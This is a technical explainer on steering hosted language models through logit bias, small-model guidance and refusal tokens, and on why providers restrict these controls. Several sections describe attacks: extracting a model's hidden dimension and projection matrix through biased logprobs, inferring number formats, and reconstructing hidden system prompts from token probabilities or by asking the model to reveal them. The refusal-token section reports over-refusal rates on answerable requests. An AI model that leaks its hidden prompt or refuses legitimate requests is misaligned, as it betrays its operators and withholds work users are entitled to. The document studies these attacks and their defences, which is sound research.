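| Token | Large model | Expert | Anti-expert | Offset | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
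| wrong | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.6 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| idiots | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −4.0 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| everywhere | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The subtraction cancels what the small models share, including much of their poor general knowledge, and leaves the difference fine-tuning made. The offset also depends on the sentence. In an essay on Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, both small models might assign the word equal probability, so the offset would be close to zero, whereas a fixed bias of −4 would still suppress the word.

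Liu, Sap and colleagues truncate the large model's list of candidate tokens before adding the offset, so the small models can only reorder tokens that are already likely under the large model.

The test used GPT-2 Large and 10,000 non-toxic openings from the collection that Gehman and colleagues built. The model continued each opening 25 times, and the first column of figures shows the share of openings for which at least one continuation counted as toxic.

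| Version of GPT-2 Large | Any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| Large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Gehman and colleagues tested a learned bias that was the same at every position, and it lowered the equivalent figure only from 48% to 39%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the offset probably did better mainly because it can respond to context.

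Perspective API, which scored both experiments, has known weaknesses, so Liu, Sap and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters picked the guided text as less toxic 10% more often than the unmodified text, and found the two equally fluent. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, but the raters compared single continuations, while the automatic measure counts an opening as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is.

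Training the small models on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text took about three minutes on one GPU and was enough to match the strongest earlier method in the comparison. A developer could therefore build an anti-expert for a narrow problem, such as the insults common in one online community.

### From toxicity to truthfulness

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same equation to give a large model the effects of chat training without changing its weights. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B as the expert and the untuned 7B model as the anti-expert, then applied the difference to larger untuned Llama 2 models with α fixed at 1. Their tests included ToxiGen, in which the model is prompted to continue hateful statements, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

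| Model | Toxic answers, ToxiGen | True and informative, TruthfulQA | Correct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 67.4% | 53.9% | 9.6% |
| 70B, untuned, with guidance | 0.0% | 85.1% | 32.0% |
| 70B, chat version | 0.0% | 79.6% | 51.8% |
| 7B, chat version alone | 0.0% | 81.3% | 23.0% |

The guided model gave more truthful answers than the chat version of the same size. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that direct training may overwrite some of a model's knowledge, which guidance leaves intact. But the small chat model by itself avoided toxic answers entirely and scored 81.3% on TruthfulQA, so most of the safety gain came from that model's training. Much of the arithmetic skill did not carry over.

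The strength α can also be adjusted at run time. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, higher values made answers steadily more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at an α of 0.4 because the model declined to answer more often beyond that point. A developer can choose a different balance between truthfulness and informativeness for a medical service than for a quiz game, without retraining.

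Proxy-tuning in this form requires all the models to share a vocabulary, because the sampler subtracts and adds scores token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. In its experiments, two 1B models from a different family, OLMo 2, guided Llama 3.1 8B. The guided model consistently did better than both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned model. Byte-level sampling widens the choice of experts but doesn't reduce the access needed to the large model.

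### Guidance through a hosted API

Two experiments on OpenAI's models show how much depends on the details of an API. In 2021, the API returned logprobs for the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu, Sap and colleagues added the offsets to those 100 values for Ada, a small GPT-3 model, and sampled from the result. The rate of toxic output fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same improvement as with full access to GPT-2. Logprobs work as well as logits here because the differences between tokens are the same.

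When Liu, Han and colleagues tried the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, they received only the top five logprobs. The chat API also started a new reply every time instead of continuing a partly written one. They could therefore apply guidance only to single-token answers.

They chose multiple-choice questions about recent news, which needed only four answer letters, and trained the expert on articles retrieved for those same questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a statistically significant gain but a small one for an expert trained on the relevant articles. The experiment also couldn't test toxicity or truthfulness in full answers, where guidance had worked best.

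### Refusal tokens

A model normally decides whether to decline a request as it writes its reply, and developers can't adjust that decision directly. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to signal the decision with a single token at the start of its reply. During fine-tuning, they put one special token before every refusal and another before every normal answer, and the model learned to write one of the two first and then refuse or answer accordingly.

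The refusal token's probability measures how strongly the model leans towards declining. The sampler can insert the token whenever that probability exceeds a threshold, or add a bias to the token's logit. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model points out that H.G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high one it accepts the false premise and invents a date of 1952.

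Llama 3 8B was trained in two versions, one with a single refusal token and one with a separate token for each of five categories of requests to decline. It was tested on CoCoNot, a set of 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. The requests to decline include unsafe ones, ones that treat the model as a person, questions without a definite answer and questions that lack necessary information. The F1 score combines the share of the model's refusals that were correct with the share of the requests it should decline that it did decline.

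| Version | F1 | Treats the model as a person, refused | No definite answer, refused | Answerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal token | 0.918 | 84.0% | 80.4% | 18.2% |
| One token, no threshold | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One token, threshold 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |
| Five tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, threshold 0.1 on two | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |

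The refusal token helped even before anyone adjusted its threshold. Lowering the threshold for the single token made the model refuse more of the requests it should, but it also made the model refuse about 36 more of the 379 answerable ones. With a separate token for each category, Jain and colleagues could lower the threshold for only the two weakest categories, and wrongful refusals hardly changed.

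A bias of +4 on the same two tokens, used instead of the threshold, raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.943. The bias multiplies each token's odds by about 55, so it would raise a refusal token's probability from 0.02 to about 0.53. Under greedy decoding, if the choice is only between the refusal and respond tokens, the formula for a classifier's threshold converts between the bias and the threshold.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 using the same queries they report results on, so the gains from tuning may be smaller on new requests. They also used a language model to label which replies were refusals, and its labels matched human labels in about 91% of the 150 cases they checked.

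The token doesn't fully determine the reply either. With the single-token version, 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token were not refusals. Many of these opened with a disclaimer, such as that the model has no personal opinions, and then answered anyway. Of the 323 replies that began with the respond token, 46 declined.

As with forced labels, the probabilities are not well calibrated. Predicted and actual refusal rates differed by 0.27 on average, and simple rescaling reduced the gap only to 0.23.

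Training a model to refuse some questions can make it refuse others that it should answer. When Jain and colleagues taught a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended, it also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, compared with almost none before. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions to the training prevented this. Developers who train a refusal token therefore need examples of questions the model should refuse and of similar questions it should answer.

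Only someone who can fine-tune the model can add such a token, and a developer can adjust it through an API only if the provider exposes it. Providers have a reason not to expose it, since a control that makes a model more cautious can also make it less cautious. Jain and colleagues themselves write that API users shouldn't have access to the respond token.

### What a fixed bias can and can't do

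A refusal token is the best fit for a fixed bias map because one token at the start of the answer determines whether the model refuses. That token should be so unlikely later that the bias makes no practical difference. At a probability of one in a million per position, a bias of +4 would produce a stray refusal token in about 1% of 200-token answers.

The other methods need a new bias at every step. The green list depends on the token just written, and the guidance offset depends on the whole text so far. If a developer computed either one for the first token and reused it for the rest of the answer, the watermark detector would check later tokens against different green lists, and the guidance would not account for the text written since.

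On a hosted model, where developers can't load a logits processor, they have to request one token at a time. Each call sends the prompt and everything written so far, so an answer of n tokens to a prompt of P tokens requires this many input tokens:

n·P + n·(n − 1) / 2

With one call per token, a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt uses 200,000 + 19,900, or about 220,000, input tokens, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary request. A provider that caches repeated text may charge less for most of these tokens, but the answer still needs 200 separate calls, which would take 100 seconds at half a second each.

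Requesting ten tokens at a time would cut the input to about 22,000 tokens over 20 calls. But each bias would then apply to ten tokens in a row, so the original green-list method would not work and guidance would be less accurate.

Every call after the first also has to continue an unfinished answer, so the API must support prefill, which many recent hosted models reject. A reasoning model might restart its hidden reasoning before each visible token, which would add to the cost.

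An API that returns logprobs but rejects logit bias can still support these methods if it accepts prefill. The developer reads the most likely tokens, adds the green-list bias or the guidance offset on their own computer, samples a token and sends it back as part of the next request. The developer can choose only from the returned tokens, and OpenAI returns at most 20. This is usually enough for fluent text, but a token outside the list can never appear, however large its offset.

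The table shows which kinds of access are enough for each method. Where the access is a per-step bias, top logprobs or full logits, watermarking and guidance on a hosted model also need prefill and one call per token. "Large map" means the API must accept a bias on thousands of tokens at once.

| Method | Fixed bias | Per-step bias | Top logprobs | Full logits | Trained-in token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
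| Watermark with one green list | Yes, with a large map | Yes, with a large map | Listed tokens only | Yes | Not needed |
| Watermark with changing green lists | No | Yes, with a large map | Listed tokens only | Yes | Not needed |
| Guidance by small models | No | Yes, with a large map | Listed tokens only | Yes | Not needed |
| Refusal token | Yes | Yes | Only if the list includes the token | Yes | Required |

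## Why providers withhold logit bias and token probabilities

The best-documented reason is to prevent model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or internal properties from its API responses. In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that logit bias and token probabilities together reveal far more about a model than the few probabilities an API returns, and Google and OpenAI changed their APIs in response. Providers have said much less about their later restrictions, so most other explanations are inferences.

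### How a bias exposes unlisted probabilities

An API that returns logprobs usually lists only the most likely tokens, but a bias can push any other token onto the list. Suppose an API lists two tokens at each position, which for the five pets are "cat" and "dog". A bias of +10 on "walrus" changes the list to "walrus", with a logprob of −0.04, and "cat", with −3.64. Subtracting the bias from the 3.60 lead of "walrus" gives −6.40, the original gap between the two logits. "Cat" had a logprob of −0.51 without the bias, so the hidden logprob of "walrus" is −6.91.

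Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* describes two methods that use a bias in this way to obtain the logprob of every token in the vocabulary. The simpler one takes one API call per token.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that token probabilities can be recovered even when the API doesn't return logprobs. Under greedy decoding, "walrus" becomes the output once its bias exceeds 6.40, so the output text is enough to find the gap between its logit and the top token's. This takes many more queries than using logprobs, because each token needs one query per bit of precision. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at 16 bits per token, recovering the probabilities at a single position takes 512,000 queries.

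Morris and colleagues wanted these probabilities because they carry information about the preceding text. Companies that build products on language models often put a hidden prompt before the user's message. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct such prompts using only the next token's probabilities. It recovered 27% of hidden prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version.

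These prompts resembled the ones the second model had trained on. It recovered only 8% of the chat model's prompts exactly on another collection, of coding tasks, and 7% on a third, of conversations. The prompts in the experiments were also limited to 64 tokens, which is short for a commercial product. Asking the model to reveal its prompt was sometimes more effective. The best of 20 such requests recovered 37% on the version without chat training, but none recovered a complete prompt from the chat version.

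*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) makes better use of token probabilities by combining them across several successive tokens, which reveals more about the prompt than a single position does.

### Why full outputs reveal a model's size

Before producing each token, a language model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. A final matrix, the projection matrix, turns the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

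The table shows an invented model with a hidden dimension of two. Each logit is a fixed combination of the two hidden numbers.

| Token | How the model computes the logit | Prompt A, state (3, 1) | Prompt B, state (1, 2) | Prompt C, state (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | twice the first number plus the second | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| dog | the first number plus twice the second | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| rabbit | the sum of both | 4 | 3 | 7 |
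| parrot | the second number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| walrus | the first number minus the second | 2 | −1 | 1 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that each value for prompt C is the sum of the values for A and B. Any other prompt would also give some weighted sum of A and B, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. Since two columns are enough to produce all the others, the outsider can infer that the hidden dimension is two. For a real model, the outsider collects outputs from different prompts until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

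Rounding makes the count slightly uncertain in practice. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six open-weight models and found the hidden dimension to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768 and traced the difference to the model, which in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An outsider can also recover the projection matrix from the same outputs, but not in its original coordinates. In the invented example, an outsider could treat the outputs for A and B as the two basic ingredients and write down a matrix that predicts every logit correctly, but its entries would differ from the real ones. Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can resolve this ambiguity from outputs alone for a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

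Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reached the same result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a February 2024 version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and found that new outputs stopped adding information at around 4,600 dimensions. They concluded that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two, and that errors in the data had inflated their estimate. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, since most known models of that width have about that many.

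Each step of that argument adds uncertainty. The measurement sets an upper limit of about 4,650, the choice of 4,096 depends on a convention, and the parameter count depends on a comparison with other companies' models. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more parameters in total.

### What the extraction recovered from OpenAI's models

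Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to test five of its models, all available on 1 January 2024. The table gives their costs in API fees. Costs marked "estimated" are for matrices they chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the projection matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
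| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000, estimated |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. It asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, so readers can't use their paper to check the estimate of 4,096.

After the coordinates of the extracted matrices were aligned with those of the real ones, the typical error per entry was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. A random matrix differed from the real weights of the open models by about 0.02, so the extracted values were close to the originals.

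The projection matrix is only the model's last layer. Ada's has about 51 million entries, with a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, but extracting it doesn't recover the layers that process the text. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to those layers and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one. They consider the result important because no one had extracted any exact parameters from a commercial language model before.

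The hidden dimension may matter more to a provider than the matrix. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size or architecture, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". The hidden dimension is part of that withheld information, and an outsider could obtain it for a few hundred dollars.

### The change of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers about the problem before publishing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. According to the paper's web page, Google changed its API within the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

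After OpenAI's change, a bias still affected the text but no longer affected the reported logprobs. If a developer gave "walrus" a bias of +100, the model wrote "walrus", but the API listed "cat" at −0.51 and "dog" at −1.39, as if there were no bias. This prevented extraction through the list of top tokens. According to the description of one extraction program, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the program worked on OpenAI's API before 3 March 2024 but not afterwards.

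Developers noticed the change because their programs stopped working. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer had been setting a bias of 100 on certain tokens so that the API would report only those tokens' probabilities, and the code had worked a month earlier. Participants in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and found that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs per position instead of 5.

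The longer list partly made up for the loss. A classifier with a few plausible labels will usually find them all among the top 20. If a label is too unlikely to make the list, the developer can now tell only that its probability is below that of the last token listed. The developer with the classification scripts, in the thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* discussed earlier, had asked for the probabilities of such tokens. Someone replying there guessed that OpenAI wanted to stop people from stealing its models.

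The change also made logit bias look broken to developers who checked only the logprobs. In the thread *Logit_bias not working as expected*, another user pointed out that the answer, a forced "B", showed the bias had worked.

OpenAI's change made extraction more expensive without making it impossible, since the text still responds to a bias. Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries different methods need to recover one logit:

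| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, changed by the bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only, with biases limited to 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without logprobs, the best method for finding a model's hidden dimension needs about 15 times as many queries, which would have raised the cost for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models from $200 to $800 to roughly $3,000 to $12,000. That would discourage a student but probably not a competing company. A provider could also look for the unusually large number of requests that use logit bias.

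Finlayson and colleagues think OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency but doubt that it offers lasting protection. The expensive part is collecting enough full outputs to describe everything the projection matrix can produce. Once someone publishes the result, others can reconstruct each new output from about as many logits as the hidden dimension, a few thousand instead of 100,000. If the provider changes the projection matrix, someone has to collect full outputs again.

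### Defences and their cost to users

Carlini and colleagues compared several defences, and the table adds the one OpenAI chose.

| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the known methods | No token bans, forced labels or steering |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Stops the method | Bans still work, but other biases don't |
| Reject requests that combine bias and logprobs | Makes it about 10 times more expensive | No logprobs for biased answers |
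| Report logprobs from before the bias | Leaves only methods that read the text | No probabilities for unlikely tokens |
| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | Less useful output |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Stops it below a certain number | The provider has to keep track of everyone's requests |
| Look for suspicious requests | Uncertain, since attackers often evade such checks | Possible false accusations |
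| Change the model's last layer | Stops or misleads it | None in the API, but the model may cost more to run |

Replacing logit bias with a ban list would suit many developers, because banning words needs only large negative biases. But the change would remove the small biases that set a classifier's threshold, the positive biases that force a label, and the offsets that steer a model away from toxic text. OpenAI hasn't made this change, and its help article still described positive biases in July 2026.

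OpenAI has set a precedent for blocking the combined use of two features. Its API once let developers get logprobs for their own prompt by combining `echo`, which repeats the prompt in the response, with the logprobs setting. This gave a probability for every word of an existing text without having to generate more. In 2023 OpenAI blocked the combination but still allowed either option alone.

Limiting biased requests is hard. The limit can't depend on the model's hidden dimension, or it would reveal that number. One person could also spread requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to compare the prompts of all its users, which would create a privacy risk.

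A provider can change the model itself and leave the API intact. It could split the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the parts, so that outputs are no longer confined to a space as small as the hidden dimension. The extra layer would be large and slow. Adding false dimensions filled with random noise takes less computation. The noise is too weak to affect the text but strong enough to mislead an outsider about the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024. Finlayson and colleagues suggest architectures whose outputs aren't confined to a small space, but this would mean training a new model.

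Finlayson and colleagues agree that removing logit bias would work, because they know of no other way to recover full outputs from such an API. But they advise against it because developers use the setting to block unwanted tokens and control text, and losing it could make the API much less useful. They also argue that a competitor gains little from learning the hidden dimension, since it doesn't reveal the full projection matrix or improve the competitor's own model. Customers, however, can use token probabilities to detect when a provider changes a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this with one token of output per request.

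Their case is strongest for the hidden dimension and weaker for hidden prompts. They acknowledge that cheaper full outputs also make it cheaper to reconstruct prompts and copy a model's behaviour, but they regard both as existing threats that their methods only make more efficient. A provider could reply that cost kept those threats small.

### Leaks through number formats and rounding

Two papers from 2026 found smaller leaks, one through logprobs and one through logit bias.

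*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) shows how to work out which number format a model uses for its logits. A 16-bit format can represent only 65,536 values, so logits in that format lie on a coarse grid. To turn logits into logprobs, the server subtracts the same constant from each one, which shifts them off the grid. If adding a single constant to all 20 logprobs moves them back onto a format's grid, the model almost certainly uses that format.

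One API call that returns logprobs is enough to identify the numerical format of a model's logits, without using logit bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used the 16-bit format bfloat16. This suggests that OpenAI changed how it runs its models between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the disclosure is minor because it reveals no weights and doesn't establish the precision of the other layers. Adding a small amount of random noise to the logprobs would hide the format.

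Chen and Gong found that adding the bias itself leaks information. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit changes nothing an outsider can observe, so the older methods recover only the differences between logits. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, because the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values doubles at each power of two. When a bias moves a logit past a power of two, the rounding can determine which of two tokens with nearly equal logits is selected.

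In one of their examples, two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. In a second case, both logits are 0.125 lower, so the probabilities are identical. With the same carefully chosen biases, the server picks the first token in one case and the second in the other, because only one of the sums of logit and bias crosses 32. The choice of token therefore reveals something about the absolute size of the logits, which even a complete list of the model's unbiased probabilities would not reveal.

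Chen and Gong tested this on a small Qwen3 model running in vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang, a third open-source engine. They recovered the exact original logits of two tokens in all 384 trials, averaging about 119 requests per trial. They also extracted the complete projection matrix of a tiny model with 260,000 parameters, again up to a change of coordinates, using only the tokens that the server picked. That took at least 1.37 million token choices for a 512-by-64 matrix, and a commercial model's matrix is thousands of times larger.

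Chen and Gong ran every experiment on their own servers, so the results don't show that any commercial API leaks this way. The method assumes greedy decoding and logits that stay exactly the same between requests. The number of requests a busy commercial server processes together changes constantly, and when they changed that number on their own server, the recovered values differed for 15 of 16 inputs.

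Their fix is to subtract the highest logit from all the others before adding any bias, which removes the absolute level before rounding. In their tests, this eliminated all 2,578 differences that had revealed the level, and it changed no greedy choice under 9,216 random biases. It changed 369 of 3,168 choices when they set the bias almost exactly where two tokens tie, which few applications would do.

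The fix leaves the differences between logits exposed, so it does nothing against the older extraction methods. But it barely affects honest users, and a provider worried about rounding can use it and still offer logit bias.

### Reasons other than extraction

The table separates the reasons that have a named source from those that outsiders have inferred.

| Reason | Status | What it could explain |
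|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Reported by Carlini and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI on the tests | The 2024 changes at Google and OpenAI |
| Competition and safety | Stated by OpenAI for keeping GPT-4's architecture secret | Secrecy about models in general |
| Better answers and fewer tool errors | Stated by Anthropic for a lower default top-p in May 2025 | That default |
| Distillation by competitors | Inferred | Limits on logprobs |
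| Weaker refusals | Inferred | Limits on bias and prefill |
| Models tuned for fixed settings | Inferred | Limits on temperature and top-p |
| Watermarking | Inferred | Anthropic's limits on temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Serving cost | Inferred | The absence of full logprobs |

Even the first reason comes from a research paper rather than a product announcement. But the paper is a well-placed source, since most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. They state that both companies changed their APIs in response to the attack.

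Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Probabilities are better training material than text alone because they show how likely the first model considered tokens it didn't output. Finlayson and colleagues mention distillation as a possible reason APIs don't return full outputs. However, a competitor can distil a model from its text, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with reasoning generated by a Gemini model, so withholding probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extraction is a greater danger to providers than distillation.

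Some decoding controls can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which gives providers a safety reason to restrict them.

Serving cost is a convincing reason to withhold full outputs, and Finlayson and colleagues think it is the likely reason. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at four bytes each, the logprobs for one position take up 400 kilobytes, so those for a 200-token answer would take up 80 megabytes. This reason hardly applies to a list of 20 logprobs or a bias map, which OpenAI limited to 300 tokens, because both are small. Supporting these features still takes engineering work with each new model, and a provider might drop them if few customers use them.

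The tuning argument applies mainly to reasoning models. Such a model learns from text it generated at particular sampling settings, and its long reasoning makes it sensitive to small changes in those settings. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a badly wrong token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a 200-token answer, the expected number of such tokens rises from 0.02 to 0.2, which most users would barely notice. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it rises from 1 to 10. A provider could reasonably fix the temperature to avoid complaints about poor answers.

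OpenAI also withholds logprobs from GPT-6 models when reasoning is on. Preventing distillation is a better explanation for this than protecting answer quality, because returning logprobs doesn't change the answer, and the answers a model gives after reasoning are the ones a competitor would most want to copy.

### Whether extraction explains the removal of temperature

Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits over a series of queries, though they leave this to future work. An outsider could in principle raise the temperature to make rare tokens more common, then estimate their probabilities by counting them. But even at a temperature of 2, measuring the 0.017 probability of "walrus" to within 1% would take more than half a million samples, while a logit bias reveals the same information in a few queries. Most tokens in a real vocabulary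 are far less likely than "walrus" and would take even more samples.

The way Anthropic restricted temperature also makes it less likely that the aim was to prevent extraction. Anthropic removed custom temperatures only from new models and still accepts them on some older ones. One would expect a security fix to cover models that customers were already using, as OpenAI's March 2024 change to logprobs did. Anthropic may still have had a security motive, since a provider may care most about protecting its newest models, but the restriction looks more like a decision about how those models should run.

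OpenAI's rules for the GPT-6 family are even harder to explain as a defense against extraction. Some of these models still accept a custom temperature and return logprobs when reasoning is off. If such a model uses the same projection matrix at every effort level, which is likely but unconfirmed, anyone trying to extract the matrix could switch reasoning off. A restriction that applies only during reasoning makes more sense as a way to keep the reasoning reliable or to make its results harder to copy.

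Watermarking is another possible explanation for Anthropic's limits, since fixing temperature, top-p and top-k would protect the random sampling that carries Claude's text watermark. It doesn't explain OpenAI's limits, since OpenAI's provenance page didn't cover text in August 2026.

Preventing extraction is a better explanation for the lack of logit bias in OpenAI's Responses endpoint. The endpoint returns logprobs, so leaving out logit bias matches the defence of never offering both together. But Responses also lacks the frequency and presence penalties, and Chat Completions still documents both logit bias and logprobs. To stop extraction, OpenAI would have had to restrict the older endpoint too, at least for every model available through both. OpenAI may have just left little-used settings out of a new product.

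## Steering a hosted model without logit bias

When a model or endpoint rejects logit bias, developers can still influence the output by giving the model instructions, restricting the format of its answer, asking for a decision instead of text, or checking the finished answer and trying again. Providers also run some checks. If none of this is strict enough, the developer can move the task to an open-weight model.

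### Telling the model which words to avoid

OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 guide that GPT-6 Astra may repeat the same phrases across sessions, and supplies a prompt to reduce this. The prompt lists words such as "delve", "foster" and "leverage", and sentence patterns such as "This isn't about X. It's about Y."

Unlike a list of token IDs, a prompt can rule out a sentence pattern, a subject or every form of a word, and it can include exceptions, such as allowing "microwave" only if the user mentions one first. Prompting works at every reasoning effort, and a 100-token list in the prompt adds only $0.0002 to a request at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens.

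However, a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid a word. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the rate at which GPT-6 models obey the list, and it tells developers to evaluate the prompts on their own model and workload. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark from Google researchers, includes forbidden words among its 25 types of instruction, but its headline score combines all of them, so a high score doesn't show how well a model avoids a word.

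The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues is a more direct measure, though it covers only small open-weight models. With a prompt alone, compliance reached at most 97%. At that rate, an application that produces 10,000 answers a day would break its rule in about 300 of them. A prompt can also backfire, as the instruction to avoid "wait" sometimes did.

Other instructions can interfere with a ban in the prompt. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it reads, and a style guide in one of those files might contradict the prompt. OpenAI recommends auditing such files.

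### How a schema constrains an answer

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, and a JSON schema describes which fields and values the data may contain. A developer can send a schema with a request, and the server then restricts the model to answers that fit it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* (copy of 26 August 2026) describes this feature, which the GPT-6 models also support.

The following schema allows an object with one field, "pet", and three possible values:

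```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "pet": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cat", "dog", "rabbit"]}},
 "required": ["pet"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

An engine that uses constrained decoding enforces the schema in four steps:

1. It converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every permitted answer.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking those rules.
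3. It masks all the others.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, moves to the next position in the grammar and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The table follows one answer through these steps. It ignores optional spaces and treats each piece of JSON as a single token.

| Text so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"pet"` |
| `{"pet"` | `:` |
| `{"pet":` | `"cat"`, `"dog"` or `"rabbit"` |
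| `{"pet":"cat"` | `}` |
| `{"pet":"cat"}` | The token that ends the answer |

The model has a choice at only one of the six positions. Real tokenizers split the text less neatly, so the engine has to check the characters in each token. It would allow a token for `"ra`, for example, because the model can still complete "rabbit".

The mask controls the form of the answer but not whether it is correct, so a schema can hide a poor fit between the input and the allowed answers, just as a forced label does. If a customer asks for help with a walrus, the mask removes "walrus" and the model has to pick one of the three animals the schema allows. The application receives an answer that is valid under the schema but names the wrong animal.

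OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases. The schema must allow that answer, for instance with an "other" value. OpenAI requires every field to be present, but the model can leave a field empty if the schema allows `null` there.

The guarantee has three exceptions. If the model refuses the request, the refusal arrives in a separate field and doesn't have to follow the schema. If the answer reaches the token limit, it may stop partway, for example at `{"pet":"ra`. OpenAI's content filter can also interrupt the answer. A program should check for all three before it reads the data.

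JSON mode, OpenAI's older and weaker feature, ensures valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows extra whitespace between its elements, so masking invalid tokens isn't enough to prevent this.

A schema is easier to use than logit bias for forcing a model to choose one of several labels. The developer doesn't need token IDs, two labels can start with the same token, and the output ends automatically after the label. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values in a schema, while its bias map held up to 300 tokens. But a schema has no setting that makes one label slightly more likely than another, so developers can't use it to adjust a classifier's threshold.

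### Banning characters and restricting tools

OpenAI's schemas can also require a string to match a regular expression, though not for fine-tuned models. In principle, developers can ban characters this way. The pattern `^[^\[\]]*$` accepts any text without square brackets, and it should work however the tokenizer joins brackets to other characters. Developers should still search the decoded text for brackets, because JSON can also represent a bracket by its character code, and a server might check only the text before decoding.

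Excluding a whole word takes a much longer pattern and can distort the text. If the pattern forbids "rabbit" and the model has already written "rabbi" from smaller tokens, the engine masks the "t", and the model has to continue the sentence as if it were about a rabbi.

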